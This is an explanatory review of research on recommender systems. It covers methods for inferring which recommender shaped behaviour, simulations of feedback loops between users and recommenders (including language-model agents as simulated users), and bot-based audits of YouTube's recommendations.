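The 2026 paper gives figures for one hidden recommender, LightGCN, a widely used form of collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users chose. LightGCN describes each user and item with a list of numbers and repeatedly blends each list with those of its neighbours in the network. The candidates also include NAIS, which recommends items similar to those in a user's history and learns which past items matter most. The table shows the mean ± standard deviation over the five runs.

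| Candidate | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| LightGCN (the true recommender) | 0.984 ± 0.011 | 0.090 ± 0.058 |
| NAIS | 0.964 ± 0.023 | 0.145 ± 0.090 |
| Hindsight infosphere | 0.954 ± 0.031 | 0.155 ± 0.095 |
| Popular papers in the author's topics | 0.851 ± 0.060 | 0.412 ± 0.110 |
| No infosphere | 0.845 ± 0.031 | 0.428 ± 0.053 |
| Popular papers | 0.756 ± 0.178 | 0.477 ± 0.204 |

The losses are evidently averages per pair, since a total over thousands of pairs would be far larger. A model that gave every pair a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.693. A loss of 0.090 means the model typically gave a 91% probability to what actually happened. The equivalent probability is 86% for NAIS and 65% with no infosphere.

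LightGCN correctly comes first, and the method clearly separates it from having no recommender and from lists of popular papers. The evidence that the method can distinguish LightGCN from NAIS is much weaker. Losses within one standard deviation of the average range from 0.03 to 0.15 for LightGCN, 0.06 to 0.23 for NAIS and 0.06 to 0.25 for the hindsight infosphere. If the runs varied independently and followed a bell curve, LightGCN would beat NAIS in only about 70% of single runs. The true figure could be higher, because some parts of the data may be harder for every candidate. The paper does not give the results for each run, which would settle this.

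Much of the uncertainty comes from training, so repeating the training many times would reduce it better than adding test pairs. When the researchers train the same design on a slightly different part of the data, each candidate's loss changes by about as much as the gap of 0.055 per pair, or more. If the models were fixed, 1,000 independent pairs would be enough to settle the question, because the gap would add up to 55 and make the outcomes e⁵⁵ times as likely under LightGCN.

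The researchers say that the other hidden recommenders gave consistent results, but they don't publish the figures. The 2025 preprint also describes its results only in words. In most conditions the matching candidate had the highest likelihood, apart from the cases already mentioned in which the hindsight infosphere did better. Guidotti and colleagues conclude in the conference paper that hidden recommenders "can be partially inferred" from interactions. The abstract of their longer 2026 workshop paper describes the detection as reliable, but "partially" fits the table better.

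### Feeds that nobody saw

None of the simulated academics in the LightGCN data saw NAIS's recommendations or the hindsight infosphere. Yet using either one cut the loss by about two-thirds, from 0.428 with no infosphere to 0.145 with NAIS and 0.155 with hindsight. A simulated feed can therefore greatly improve predictions even if it never influenced anyone.

This is not surprising for NAIS, which learns from the same publication record as LightGCN and probably suggests many of the same papers, but it is a problem for the method in general. In the imagined academic world without recommenders, the model could still learn from LightGCN's suggestions which authors have similar interests, including authors too far apart in the network for a two-layer model to connect. The loss would probably fall, and the method would wrongly identify LightGCN as the hidden recommender.

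Guidotti and colleagues include "no infosphere" among the candidates, so their method can in principle be used to infer that there was no recommender. A good check would be to simulate academics who have no feed and respond only to their own histories, and see whether the method selects "no infosphere". Their published figures do not cover this case.

### Recommenders outside the list

The method selects the candidate algorithm with the lowest loss, so it always returns one, even if all of them are wrong. If academics had relied on a search service unlike any of the candidates, the method would still return whichever one predicted best, and nothing in the output would indicate a mistake. The workshop abstract lists unknown recommenders and recommenders that change over time as unsolved problems.

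Real platforms are likely to fall outside any list of this kind. Facebook's feed combines the predictions of more than 100 models, while LightGCN is a single published algorithm. Academics also use several services, and two authors may use different ones, but the formula assumes one recommender for everybody. A researcher could add mixtures of recommenders to the list, but each mixture would require simulating all the feeds and training another model.

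The method may also not detect small differences between recommenders. A regulator may already know that a platform uses some sort of collaborative filtering and want to know whether it gives extra weight to angry posts. In the published figures, the method can barely tell LightGCN from NAIS, and two versions of the same ranker that differ in one weight would produce feeds more similar than theirs.

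The test data also favour the method, because the same kind of model produced the data and then tried to recognise their source. A method looks better than it is when the test data fit its assumptions exactly, which engineers who infer causes from measurements call an "inverse crime". The simulated academics seem easier to predict than real ones. With no infosphere, accuracy was 0.845 on the LightGCN data, against 0.78 to 0.80 on the real record in 2024, although the researchers had also changed how they trained the model in between.

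The 2025 preprint also concludes from these tests that the recommender-neutral model would be suitable for simulating how different recommenders affect realistic social networks. Its evidence is that the simulated academics behave differently under different recommenders. Such a simulation needs this difference, but the difference does not show that real people would respond in the same way or as strongly.

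### Real data with a known recommender

Neither the preprint nor the conference paper tries the method on a real platform where the recommender's workings are known. The film site MovieLens would be a good candidate because its owners have published how it chooses films. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. New users first give points to groups of films and rate 15 films from a small pool of well-known titles. They can then choose between four algorithms, and the default is based on the similarity between films. Until November 2014, the final order depended on the algorithm's prediction alone. Since then, it has depended 90% on the prediction and 10% on how many ratings a film received in the past year.

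Researchers could run the recognition method on ratings from before and after the change. The method would have to pick the right algorithm from the four and then detect a 10% popularity bonus. The site's owners could check the answers.

There is good evidence that MovieLens ratings carry traces of the site's recommender. Fan and colleagues studied 4.2 million ratings from 24,812 users between 2015 and 2018. Almost half of the users entered all their ratings in a single day, recalling films they had seen over many years. The order of their ratings therefore reflects the order in which the site listed the films much more than when they watched them. When the team shuffled the order of ratings in the training data but not in the test data, the share of users whose last film appeared in the best model's top ten fell from 13.8% to 7.2%. Two other models that use the order lost 42% and 52% of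 their accuracy. Fan and colleagues suggest that a high score on MovieLens may largely reflect how well a model matches the site's own algorithm.

Fan and colleagues' results also show that the best predictor may not be the real recommender. Two of the seven models they compared closely resemble algorithms that MovieLens offers, one using the similarity between films and the other a form of matrix factorisation. But the best model was TiSASRec, a neural network that uses the order of a person's ratings and the time between them, and it is not one of the site's four algorithms. Fan and colleagues' models predict ratings directly, whereas Guidotti and colleagues' method simulates feeds for a user model. But both rely on predictive success, and a flexible model can predict well by picking up patterns that have several causes.

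In an earlier attempt to detect recommenders from behaviour, *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) did use real data. They tried to work out how much of a table of ratings was due to a recommender, without comparing candidate recommenders. They treat the observed ratings as the sum of true preferences and ratings that the recommender caused, and say that separating the two is impossible without strong assumptions. They assume that the recommender works by similarity between items, that users accept its suggestions with a fixed probability α, and that its effect is too small to outweigh people's own tastes.

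Under these assumptions the correction is short. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the table into separate patterns of taste, each with a strength σ. The true strength of each pattern is then:

σ(true) = −1 ÷ (2ασ) + √(1 ÷ (4α²σ²) + 1 ÷ α)

Sinha and colleagues set α = 1 for all their real data, which shrinks a pattern with an observed strength of 2 to 0.78, but one with a strength of 0.2 only to 0.19. The method thus attributes much of any dominant pattern to the recommender, because feedback loops make strong patterns stronger. The researchers then compare the corrected ratings with the observed ones and calculate the share that the recommender seems to have affected.

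The shares mostly match what the researchers knew about the data. They were 4% and 5% in two samples from Jester, a set of joke ratings collected without a recommender. The share was 27% for Netflix, which used a recommender, and 28%, 30% and 38% for three versions of the MovieLens data. But a joke site differs from Netflix in many other ways. MusicLab offers a fairer comparison, because it was an experiment in which only some listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song. The share was 15% for those who could see the download counts and 11% for those who could not, a small difference in the expected direction.

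The method also gave 15% to 22% for three sets of beer and wine ratings, higher than the 12% for a set of food reviews, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that drinkers may simply agree on certain things, such as the age of a wine. Their formula cannot distinguish shared taste from a recommender's influence, because both produce a strong pattern.

### The case against relying on audits

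Guidotti and colleagues accept that their method is a first attempt, but argue that it has advantages over audits, in which researchers test a live recommender. Audits cover few users for a short time. They often rely on staged behaviour that may not resemble what happens on a full platform, and their findings may go out of date when the company changes its algorithm. Public records of ordinary behaviour can cover millions of people over many years, including past years when nobody ran an audit.

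The last advantage, being able to study past recommenders, is the hardest for an audit to match, because a researcher can't open an account in 2019 to find out what a platform was doing then. The argument is weaker for recommenders that change, because the method trains on a whole year of behaviour at a time. If a company replaced its ranker in June, the training data would mix behaviour from before and after the change. Shorter periods would help, but would leave less data for training, and the results already vary a good deal from run to run.

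An audit also records what the recommender actually showed the accounts involved, while the recognition method infers what people were shown from what they did afterwards. Guidotti and colleagues expect the two to complement each other. Researchers could combine them by using an audit to draw up the list of candidate recommenders and then checking which one best predicts the behaviour of ordinary users. The audit would reduce the risk that the true recommender is missing from the list, but the researchers would still have to show that a low loss reflects what people saw and not just what they like.

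## Simulations of the loop between users and recommenders

Guidotti and colleagues' recognition method treats the recommender as fixed for a whole year. Real recommenders retrain as people use them, so what someone clicks on in March affects what they see in April. Public logs of items shown at random are too short to follow this process, so researchers simulate the loop. They can then run it for as many rounds as they like and change the recommender while keeping the users the same.

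### One turn of the loop

Most of these simulations repeat four steps:

1. The recommender ranks the items for each simulated user and shows the top of the list.
2. A choice rule determines which item the user picks.
3. The software adds the pick to the user's history.
4. The recommender retrains on the enlarged data, and the next round begins.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives an example of how the loop can hide differences between users. One user likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. In the first round the recommender happens to show both of them a drama, and both rate it highly. The recommender infers that they like drama and shows them more of it. After several rounds the data contain only high ratings for dramas, and the two users look identical, even though their tastes never changed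 and all their ratings were honest. Showing both of them one science fiction film would have revealed the difference.

In a simulation, the researcher sets every user's taste and can therefore calculate what the best recommendations would have been. The researcher can also find out what a different recommender would have shown users, just by rerunning the simulation with that recommender.

### More alike, but no better off

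Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, built a simulation that several later studies reuse or adapt. It has 100 users, and ten new items appear in each round. Every user picks exactly one item per round and never picks the same item twice. Each item has a utility for each user, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the user would get out of it, which depends on how well the item's features match the user's taste. Users know most of this utility in advance, 98% on average. They pick the item with the highest score:

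score = (utility the user knows about) × (position in the list)^−0.8

An item in first place keeps its full value, and an item in tenth place keeps 16%. If a film worth 0.3 to a user is in first place and a film worth 0.9 is in tenth, their scores are 0.30 and 0.14, so the user picks the film worth less to them.

The study compares four common types of recommender, which rank items by popularity, match items' features to the user (content filtering), use matrix factorisation, or suggest what the user's social connections picked (social filtering). It also includes two baselines, a recommender that orders items at random and an ideal one that ranks them by their true utility. Chaney and colleagues argue that comparing against these baselines reduces the influence of their assumptions about users.

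The recommenders ran on two schedules. In one, they trained once, after 50 rounds of random showings, and then ran unchanged for another 50. In the other, they started after ten random rounds and retrained in each of the next 90. (The paper also says that the simulation runs for 1,000 rounds, but the schedules add up to 100.)

To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the one the recommender represented as most similar. They then calculated the pair's Jaccard index, the number of items both users had picked divided by the number that either had picked. Two users with 20 items each, five in common, have an index of 5 ÷ 35, or 0.14. People with similar tastes should pick some of the same items, so the researchers subtracted the same pair's index under the ideal recommender.

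When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender and then drifted back. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in utility. When users were paired at random instead, the popularity recommender had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest.

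The users who got the least utility, relative to the ideal recommender, were generally the ones who had become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these are people with unusual tastes, whom a simplified model of preferences describes badly. The "decreases utility" in the title refers to losses measured against a recommender that knows everyone's true preferences, which no real system could match. Simulated users also know nearly everything about each item before they pick it, whereas people choosing a film know much less. A real recommender may therefore help people discover things in a way the simulation mostly leaves out.

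Users' tastes stay fixed throughout the simulation, so the study shows that a feedback loop can make behaviour more uniform, but not that it changes what people like. Similarity between users is also different from concentration on a few items. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated their choices on fewer items. In a preliminary test, correcting the training data with a method similar to the inverse propensity weighting described earlier raised utility and made users less alike.

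### Running it again

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt this simulation to demonstrate a general software package for simulating recommenders. They ran 400 trials for each recommender and schedule, while the original averaged over ten. Their curves did not match the originals exactly, but the results were similar in kind. Retraining in every round made users much more alike than training once did, and the random recommender performed about the same as the ideal one.

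Lucherini and colleagues worked only from the published paper, without asking for the original code, and found that the paper could be read in several ways. For example, it was unclear whether a new item stayed in a user's list permanently or appeared only once. They tried many versions and chose the one whose results were closest to the original. This weakens the replication, because a version chosen for its agreement with the original isn't fully independent evidence. They also note that the original figures had no confidence intervals, so they could not tell whether the remaining differences were due to chance.

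They then added creators who make more of whatever users picked in the last round. Each creator's output narrowed over time under every recommender, including the random one, and it narrowed most under the popularity and social recommenders. So creators can narrow what is on offer even when the ranking does not favour anything.

It is less clear whether users also grew more alike in this version. Lucherini and colleagues used a new measure, the average distance between the items that two users typically pick, because the Jaccard index can miss the effect of creators changing their work. Two people who each follow a different creator share no items, even if the creators' work becomes more similar. The researchers report that this distance rose more than it needed to, and they interpret the rise as users growing alike. But a larger distance would normally mean that users had grown further apart.

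Simulations are generally hard to compare. Lucherini and colleagues reviewed 15 studies that simulated recommenders, the spread of information or the spread of opinions. Twelve used their own software, and hardly any two measured results the same way, even when they studied the same topic, such as filter bubbles.

### Correcting for the loop

Krauth and colleagues try to remove the loop's effect on what the recommender learns. Their method is a form of inverse propensity weighting for companies that know their own recommender's propensities. Ordinary weighting fails for the many recommenders that never show a user the same item twice, because an item's propensity drops to zero once the user has seen it.

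Krauth and colleagues get round this by using the rounds in which the item could still appear. In the simplest case, the recommender shows one item to one user in each round and never repeats a pair. If there are N possible pairs of user and item, and the recommender showed a pair in round s with propensity p, then by round t its rating gets the weight:

weight = N ÷ (N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t) ÷ (N − s + 1) × 1 ÷ p]

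The 1 ÷ p term is the usual correction for how likely the pair was to be shown. The t − s term makes up for the rounds since it was shown, when the pair could not appear again.

Ratings count for more when the recommender was less likely to collect them. Consider the rating collected in round three of a small system with ten pairs, after five rounds. Eight pairs were left in round three, so if the recommender picked at random, the propensity was one in eight and the weight is 10. If it strongly favoured the pair, with a propensity of 0.5, the weight falls to 4.6. If it was very unlikely to pick the pair, with a propensity of 0.02, the weight rises to 47.5.

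The method assumes that every item had some chance of being shown to every person at some point, and that a person would rate an item the same way whenever they saw it. The second assumption rules out boredom and changing tastes, which are among the concerns about feedback loops. Krauth and colleagues say that modeling how preferences change over time could relax this assumption.

In one test, 3,000 simulated users received 30 items each, and the recommender was ten times as likely to show an item from a user's top 100 as any other. The model trained on the first 20 items per user and predicted ratings for randomly chosen ones. Its average squared error was 2.001 with no correction, 1.896 with the best earlier correction and 1.818 with the new one, which is about 9% lower than with no correction. The test suits the method because the simulated recommender's probabilities are known and every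 unseen item has some chance of appearing. A feed that always shows the highest-scoring posts would meet neither condition.

Krauth and colleagues also tested whether the loop causes people to grow alike. They compared three versions of the same matrix factorisation recommender, which differed only in their training data:

- The ordinary version learned from users' responses to its own recommendations.
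- The corrected version learned from the same kind of data, with the weights above.
- The "uniform" version made recommendations in the same way but learned from ratings of randomly chosen items, so it had no feedback loop.

They ran all three in two simulated worlds. In the one based on MovieLens ratings, the ordinary version gave users more similar recommendations than the uniform version did, and the correction reduced the similarity. In their version of Chaney and colleagues' world, the uniform and corrected versions both made recommendations more alike than the ordinary one did, so the loop had, if anything, reduced the similarity between users' recommendations.

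Chaney and colleagues compared their recommenders with an ideal one, but a recommender can fall short of the ideal for reasons unrelated to the loop. Krauth and colleagues point to the way matrix factorisation simplifies people's tastes and to the amount of data it has. They also based their measure on the items the recommender showed, whereas Chaney and colleagues based theirs on the items users picked. Both studies found that retrained recommenders can make people more alike, but the later one shows that removing the feedback loop may not fix this.

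### More varied shoppers, less varied shopping

Both of these studies use mostly invented users, whereas *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 American customers who bought something every month. The 1,561 items seem to be product categories, such as vitamins. The simulation learns from six months of purchases and then runs for two years. On each simulated day, the same customers shop as on the real day and buy the same number of things, but the simulation determines what they buy. The recommender retrains every month on the latest four months of data.

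The researchers varied the adoption rate, which is how often a customer picks from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently, from 0 to 1. The table compares customers who always follow the recommender with customers who never do, for the two recommenders that differed most. LightGCN is the method from the previous section, and NeuMF combines matrix factorisation with a neural network.

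| | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of each customer's purchases | down 11% | down 35% |
| Variety of purchases across all customers | down 28% | about the same |
| Similarity between customers | up 110% | down 33% |

Individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions. Suppose each customer buys mostly one kind of thing, such as cat food or garden tools, and together they buy from far more than 20 categories. If they all start to spread their purchases evenly over the same 20 popular categories, each has a more varied basket, but together they buy a narrower range of things. LightGCN was an extreme case because it recommended only the 20 most popular categories. Sales of everything else stayed at their starting level for the whole two years.

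All the recommenders except NeuMF made individual customers' purchases more varied but purchases overall less varied. NeuMF, the most accurate, raised sales across the whole range, but the extra sales of niche products came from customers who had bought them before. Individual diversity changed mainly among medium and heavy buyers. The tenth of customers who bought least hardly changed, probably because the recommenders had too little data on them. Barlacchi and colleagues say that the split between individual and collective diversity matches the results of an earlier experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a real online shop.

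"Individual diversity" here measures only how evenly customers spread their purchases over the categories they have bought. Someone who buys only cat food therefore counts as perfectly diverse, and buying a few books as well lowers their score.

The rule for independent choices has a more serious weakness. Each customer chooses from a set of items in which 40% are generally popular, 40% are from the customer's own history and 20% are new to them. The attraction of each item is:

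attraction = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ ÷ (1 + s) + random noise

Here s is how much everyone buys the item, G is how uneven the customer's purchases are, and λ sets a small bonus for rare items. The remaining term, c, is the customer's average number of purchases. It is the same for every item, so it cancels out when the formula turns attractions into probabilities. The formula has no term for how well an item suits the customer. Individual taste comes in only through the 40% of items from their own history.

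Customers who follow the recommender pick from its list in proportion to its scores. When the adoption rate is 1, every simulated purchase comes from those scores, so the recommender retrains on what is effectively its own output. The figures in the table are therefore better evidence of how the algorithms drift when nothing corrects them than of how shoppers behave.

### Language models as simulated users

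Some researchers have replaced formulas like this with large language models. They give a model a description of a person and a list of recommended items, and ask it what that person would do. These simulated users are called agents.

*User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents RecAgent, an early simulation of the loop between users and recommenders. Each agent has a memory of what it has done and a profile that includes its age, job, personality and interests. It receives five film recommendations at a time and can click, ask for more, search, chat with another agent or post a message to friends. The recommender uses matrix factorisation and retrains after every round on the agents' picks, including those they found by searching.

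In a simulation of 50 agents over 50 rounds, the variety of recommended categories, measured by entropy, started to fall after about five rounds and ended about 8.5% below its peak. Entropy is high when recommendations cover many categories evenly and low when they cluster in a few. Wang and colleagues call the narrowing an information cocoon, which means much the same as filter bubble. Replacing one of the five recommendations with a random film from round 20 onwards raised the entropy. Replacing more films raised it further, but the agents rated the recommendations as less satisfying.

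Wang and colleagues also checked the agents against real people. They took the last films that each of 20 MovieLens users had watched, mixed them with other films, and asked the agents to pick out the ones the user had watched. The agents did about 68% better than the best older simulator and 8% worse than people doing the same task. In a separate test, human judges scored the believability of the agents' chats and posts. Most scores were above 4 out of 5, but after 15 rounds all of them had fallen below 4. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents' memories had become too full. The information cocoon experiment ran for 50 rounds, so the agents were probably less believable in its later rounds.

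*SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a short-video platform with 20 agents and more than 4,000 real videos from a Chinese platform. The agents can't watch the videos, so each receives text describing five videos per round, with the title, a tag, three levels of category and the creator's popularity. The agent then decides whether to watch, like, comment on, save, skip or dislike each one. The recommender, again based on matrix factorisation, learns from these responses, weighting some more than others.

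The variety of videos dropped sharply in the first few rounds. It partly recovered when the researchers gave the agents a reason for using the app, such as entertainment or finding information, but stayed low when they gave the agents randomly chosen personality scores. The recommender was the same in both cases, so changing the prompt was enough to change whether the narrowing lasted.

The study also counts how many agents are in a "filter bubble", defined as having seen fewer categories than the median agent. This is a poor measure of narrowing. If all 20 agents saw only sports videos, none would be below the median, so none would count as being in a bubble. If all of them saw a wide range of categories but some saw slightly more than others, up to ten would count. The number can therefore rise because agents have become less equal in how many categories they see, without their feeds having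 narrowed.

One agent skipped a video about a phone because the phone seemed cheap and the agent's profile gave a budget of 2,000 to 3,000 yuan. Sukiennik and colleagues treat such responses as a sign that the agents capture the effects of demographics. The responses may only show that a language model follows its instructions. A person with that budget might well watch a video about a terrible cheap phone for fun.

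In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask whether generative recommenders narrow what people see more than traditional ones do. Their simulations are much larger, with about 5,000 agents for office products and 19,000 for toys and games. A traditional recommender scores each item in the catalogue, while a newer generative recommender gives each item a short code and writes out the code of the item it recommends one part at a time. Items with similar codes share their first parts, so a bias towards one opening could affect all the items that share it.

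The agents are based on real Amazon reviewers. A language model, Qwen3-8B, writes a profile from each reviewer's past purchases. In each of 15 rounds, the agent receives this profile, its recent picks with the reasons for them, and descriptions of five recommended products, then must pick one of the products. The model updates the profile every five rounds. The recommender retrains after every round on all the agents' histories.

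The table shows the average Jaccard index between two users' recommendations in the final round. If two lists of five products share one product, the index is 0.11, and if they share two, it is 0.25.

| Recommender | Type | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
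| OneRec | generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to making users' recommendations alike. The results for office products clearly support this. Under SASRec, which is not generative, users' lists overlapped about as much as if any two people shared nearly two of their five products. But for toys and games, the generative recommender OneRec ended with the highest similarity of the four, after a spike to 0.103 in the fourth round. With only two recommenders of each type and one clear exception, the evidence supports a claim about TIGER better than one about generative recommenders as a whole.

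The variety of categories each user saw fell in most cases, and fastest under the traditional recommenders. OneRec was again the exception for toys and games, where variety at the most detailed category level stayed about 50% above its first-round value. These figures are relative to each recommender's own first round, so a recommender that starts with a narrow selection can appear to preserve variety well.

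The generative recommenders also came to use a smaller range of codes. This narrowing was weaker in larger models, and when the codes came from the products' descriptions rather than from patterns in users' behaviour. Those patterns may carry a bias towards popular products into the codes.

### What a simulated writer has read

In all three of these simulations, the agents respond to items that a recommender shows them. Other simulators predict what people write and may have no recommender. For example, *TWICE* (Jin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) generates the posts that a given Twitter user might write. Its data cover 34,330 users, each with several years of posts on average, and its tests use a sample of 977.

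TWICE writes a post y from three inputs:

P(y | profile, the user's own earlier posts, current event)

The profile includes details such as age, career, personality and writing style. The software groups the earlier posts around life events and retrieves those most relevant to the current event. It then drafts the post and rewrites it in the user's style. None of the inputs describes what was in the user's feed.

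TWICE would generate the same post whatever feed the person had, so researchers can't use it to study what would happen if the feed changed. Leaving out the feed matters less if the goal is to predict what the person will do under the same recommender.

A simulator with no input for the feed may also attribute the feed's influence to the person. Suppose a recommender showed someone dozens of posts about a rail strike, and they wrote five angry posts about it. A simulator that has only the five posts will treat anger about strikes as part of that person's character and reproduce it even when the simulated feed never mentions the strike. Experiments are needed to measure whether and how much feeds change what people write, but leaving the feed out of a simulator amounts to assuming that they don't.

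The current event could supply some of this missing information, because people often learn about events from their feeds. But the events appear to come from the users' own posts, so the simulator receives an event only if the person wrote about it. Most of the similarity between simulated and real posts seems to come from the event. With one language model, a version of TWICE that received only the event scored 0.716 for similarity in meaning to the real post, compared with 0.728 for the full version.

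Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures correlations between past events and later posts, not what causes people to change. One remedy would be to add what the person was shown as a fourth input. To train the model with it, researchers would need records of exposure or an estimate of it, such as the simulated infospheres described earlier.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

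One reason to simulate the loop, Yang and colleagues point out, is that it would be difficult to run several recommenders on real people for many rounds, and harder still to repeat the study under the same conditions. Lucherini and colleagues add that simulations avoid the ethical problems of experimenting on users and can show how large effects arise from many small choices.

These results are only as good as the rule the simulated users follow to choose items. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work by Zeng and others showing that swapping one plausible model of human choice for another significantly changes what a simulation predicts about diversity. The studies above use different choice rules, and this affects their results. Chaney and colleagues' users strongly prefer items near the top of the list, so the recommender has a lot of influence over what they choose. Barlacchi and colleagues'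 shoppers are drawn to popular products even without a recommender. If the rule makes people follow the list, a recommender that shows everyone similar lists will make them alike almost by definition.

Several of the simulations also force users to pick something. Yang and colleagues' agents choose one of every five products they are shown, while real users ignore most of what they are shown. A real shopper who sees five dull products buys nothing, which gives the recommender some indication that it has gone wrong. A simulated shopper has to pick the least dull one, and the recommender counts that as a success. This could make feedback loops look stronger than they are. By the final round, each agent has made 15 simulated picks, which is more than the number of real purchases in an average history (11 for office products and 9 for toys and games).

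The best test would be to start a simulation at some point in the past and compare it with what people really did next. Barlacchi and colleagues could have done this because they had the real purchases for the two years they simulated. They used those purchases to decide who shopped each day, but compared the simulated results with the starting data. They recognise that their framework needs checking against real behaviour over time. Agreement would not prove the choice rule right, since Amazon's own recommender influenced the real purchases, but a clear mismatch would show that something was wrong. The online game would offer a stronger test because its public log covers the time before and after it introduced a recommender, so the simulation would have to predict how players' behaviour changed.

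Tests that compare agents with people cover single choices or short sequences. An agent that picks the right film from a list may still not drift as a person would over 50 rounds. A small bias in each choice, such as a slight preference for famous films, would barely affect the score on a single test, but the recommender would learn from it and feed it back in every round.

Language models add a further problem, because they may have been trained on the data used to test them. MovieLens ratings and Amazon reviews have been public for years, and a model's training text may include them, or many discussions of the same films and products. An agent that picks the right film for a MovieLens user may be using memorized patterns of which films tend to go together in that dataset, rather than predicting what a person with that history would enjoy. Researchers could test for this with ratings from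 after the model's training ended, or with invented films.

The agents may also be more alike than the people they represent. All of Yang and colleagues' agents are the same language model with different profiles, set to give its single most likely answer each time. If that model favours a certain brand of toy, thousands of agents may share the preference, and their choices will push the recommender towards that brand. Comparisons between the four recommenders are more reliable than the absolute figures, because the agents' shared habits affect all four. But the comparisons are reliable only if those habits affect all four about equally.

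## Tests of live recommenders with automated accounts

The simulations in the last section used simulated users and a recommender that the researchers ran themselves. Researchers can also connect simulated users to a real recommender by opening accounts on YouTube, TikTok or X that software operates. They don't need the company's logs, and they get a full record of what the platform offered each account.

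*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes an algorithm audit as feeding an algorithm many inputs and drawing conclusions from its outputs. In a sock-puppet audit, the inputs are the actions of fake accounts, or bots. Researchers first give each account a history, for example by having it watch 100 conservative videos. They then compare what the platform recommends to accounts with different histories.

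Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, tested YouTube with 100,000 automated accounts. Each account watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. The software then saved the account's homepage and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestion up to 20 times in a row.

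To place a video on the political scale, the researchers looked at people who had tweeted it, and counted how many well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

Slant scores run from −1 to +1, and a video counts as very right from +0.6 upwards. The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58.0% of the very-left ones. As the very-right accounts followed the up-next suggestions, the share of very-right videos among them rose by 37%. There was no comparable rise for the very-left accounts. The videos barely became more extreme, and the average slant for very-right accounts moved only from 0.77 to 0.79. Channels on existing lists of extremist, conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels supplied 1.2% of suggestions at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, and about 36%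 of accounts were shown at least one.

### Recommender or viewer

These results show that YouTube offers right-wing videos to accounts that have watched right-wing videos, but not that the recommender makes people watch more of them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, argue that an ordinary audit can't show this effect because it has no record of what the same person would have watched without the recommendations. Suppose 30% of the videos an account reaches by following recommendations are far-right. If 40% of the videos would have been far-right when the person whose tastes the account imitates searched and visited favourite channels instead, the recommendations are milder than the person's own choices.

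The alternative is a panel, a group of people who let a company record their browsing. Earlier panel studies found that people do not, on average, watch more radical YouTube videos over time, and that those who watch them also tend to visit similar sites. This suggests that the viewing reflects people's own tastes. But a panel records only what people clicked, so researchers cannot tell what YouTube offered them or what they would have watched without recommendations.

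### Four bots with one history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two methods. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, supplied desktop browsing records for a panel of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. From the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, the researchers took 24,871 sequences of 120 videos each. About 66% of the sequences were almost entirely centrist, and only 1.12% were mostly far-right.

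The researchers picked 125 sequences, whose viewers they call focal users. They deliberately included many far-right ones: 32 were centrist and 93 came from the far-right group, which they divided into low, medium and high far-right viewing. For each focal user, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. Then they split up:

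- The control bot watched the 60 videos that the real person watched next.
- The up-next bot always played the first video in the sidebar.
- The random-sidebar bot picked any of the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
- The random-homepage bot picked any of the top 15 videos on the homepage.

YouTube gives different recommendations even to identical accounts, so the researchers repeated the experiment an average of 2.61 times per focal user. This produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

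Every video got a partisan score based on its channel, with negative numbers for the left and positive ones for the right. The average score is zero and the standard deviation is 0.08. The study treats anything within 0.08 of zero as centre, 0.08 to 0.16 as right, and anything above that as far-right. It then defines a person's preference as a difference:

preference = control bot's partisan score − rule-following bot's partisan score

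If the person's next videos averaged 0.15 and the up-next bot's averaged 0.10, the preference is 0.05. A positive number means the person went further right than the recommendations would have taken them. The table gives the estimates.

| Rule the bot followed | Estimated preference | In standard deviations of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

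All three estimates are positive, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. The effect was larger for people who watched more far-right videos. Each far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the up-next gap, so 20 of them would add 0.06, twice the estimate in the table. The gap did not change as the bots went further into the second 60 videos.

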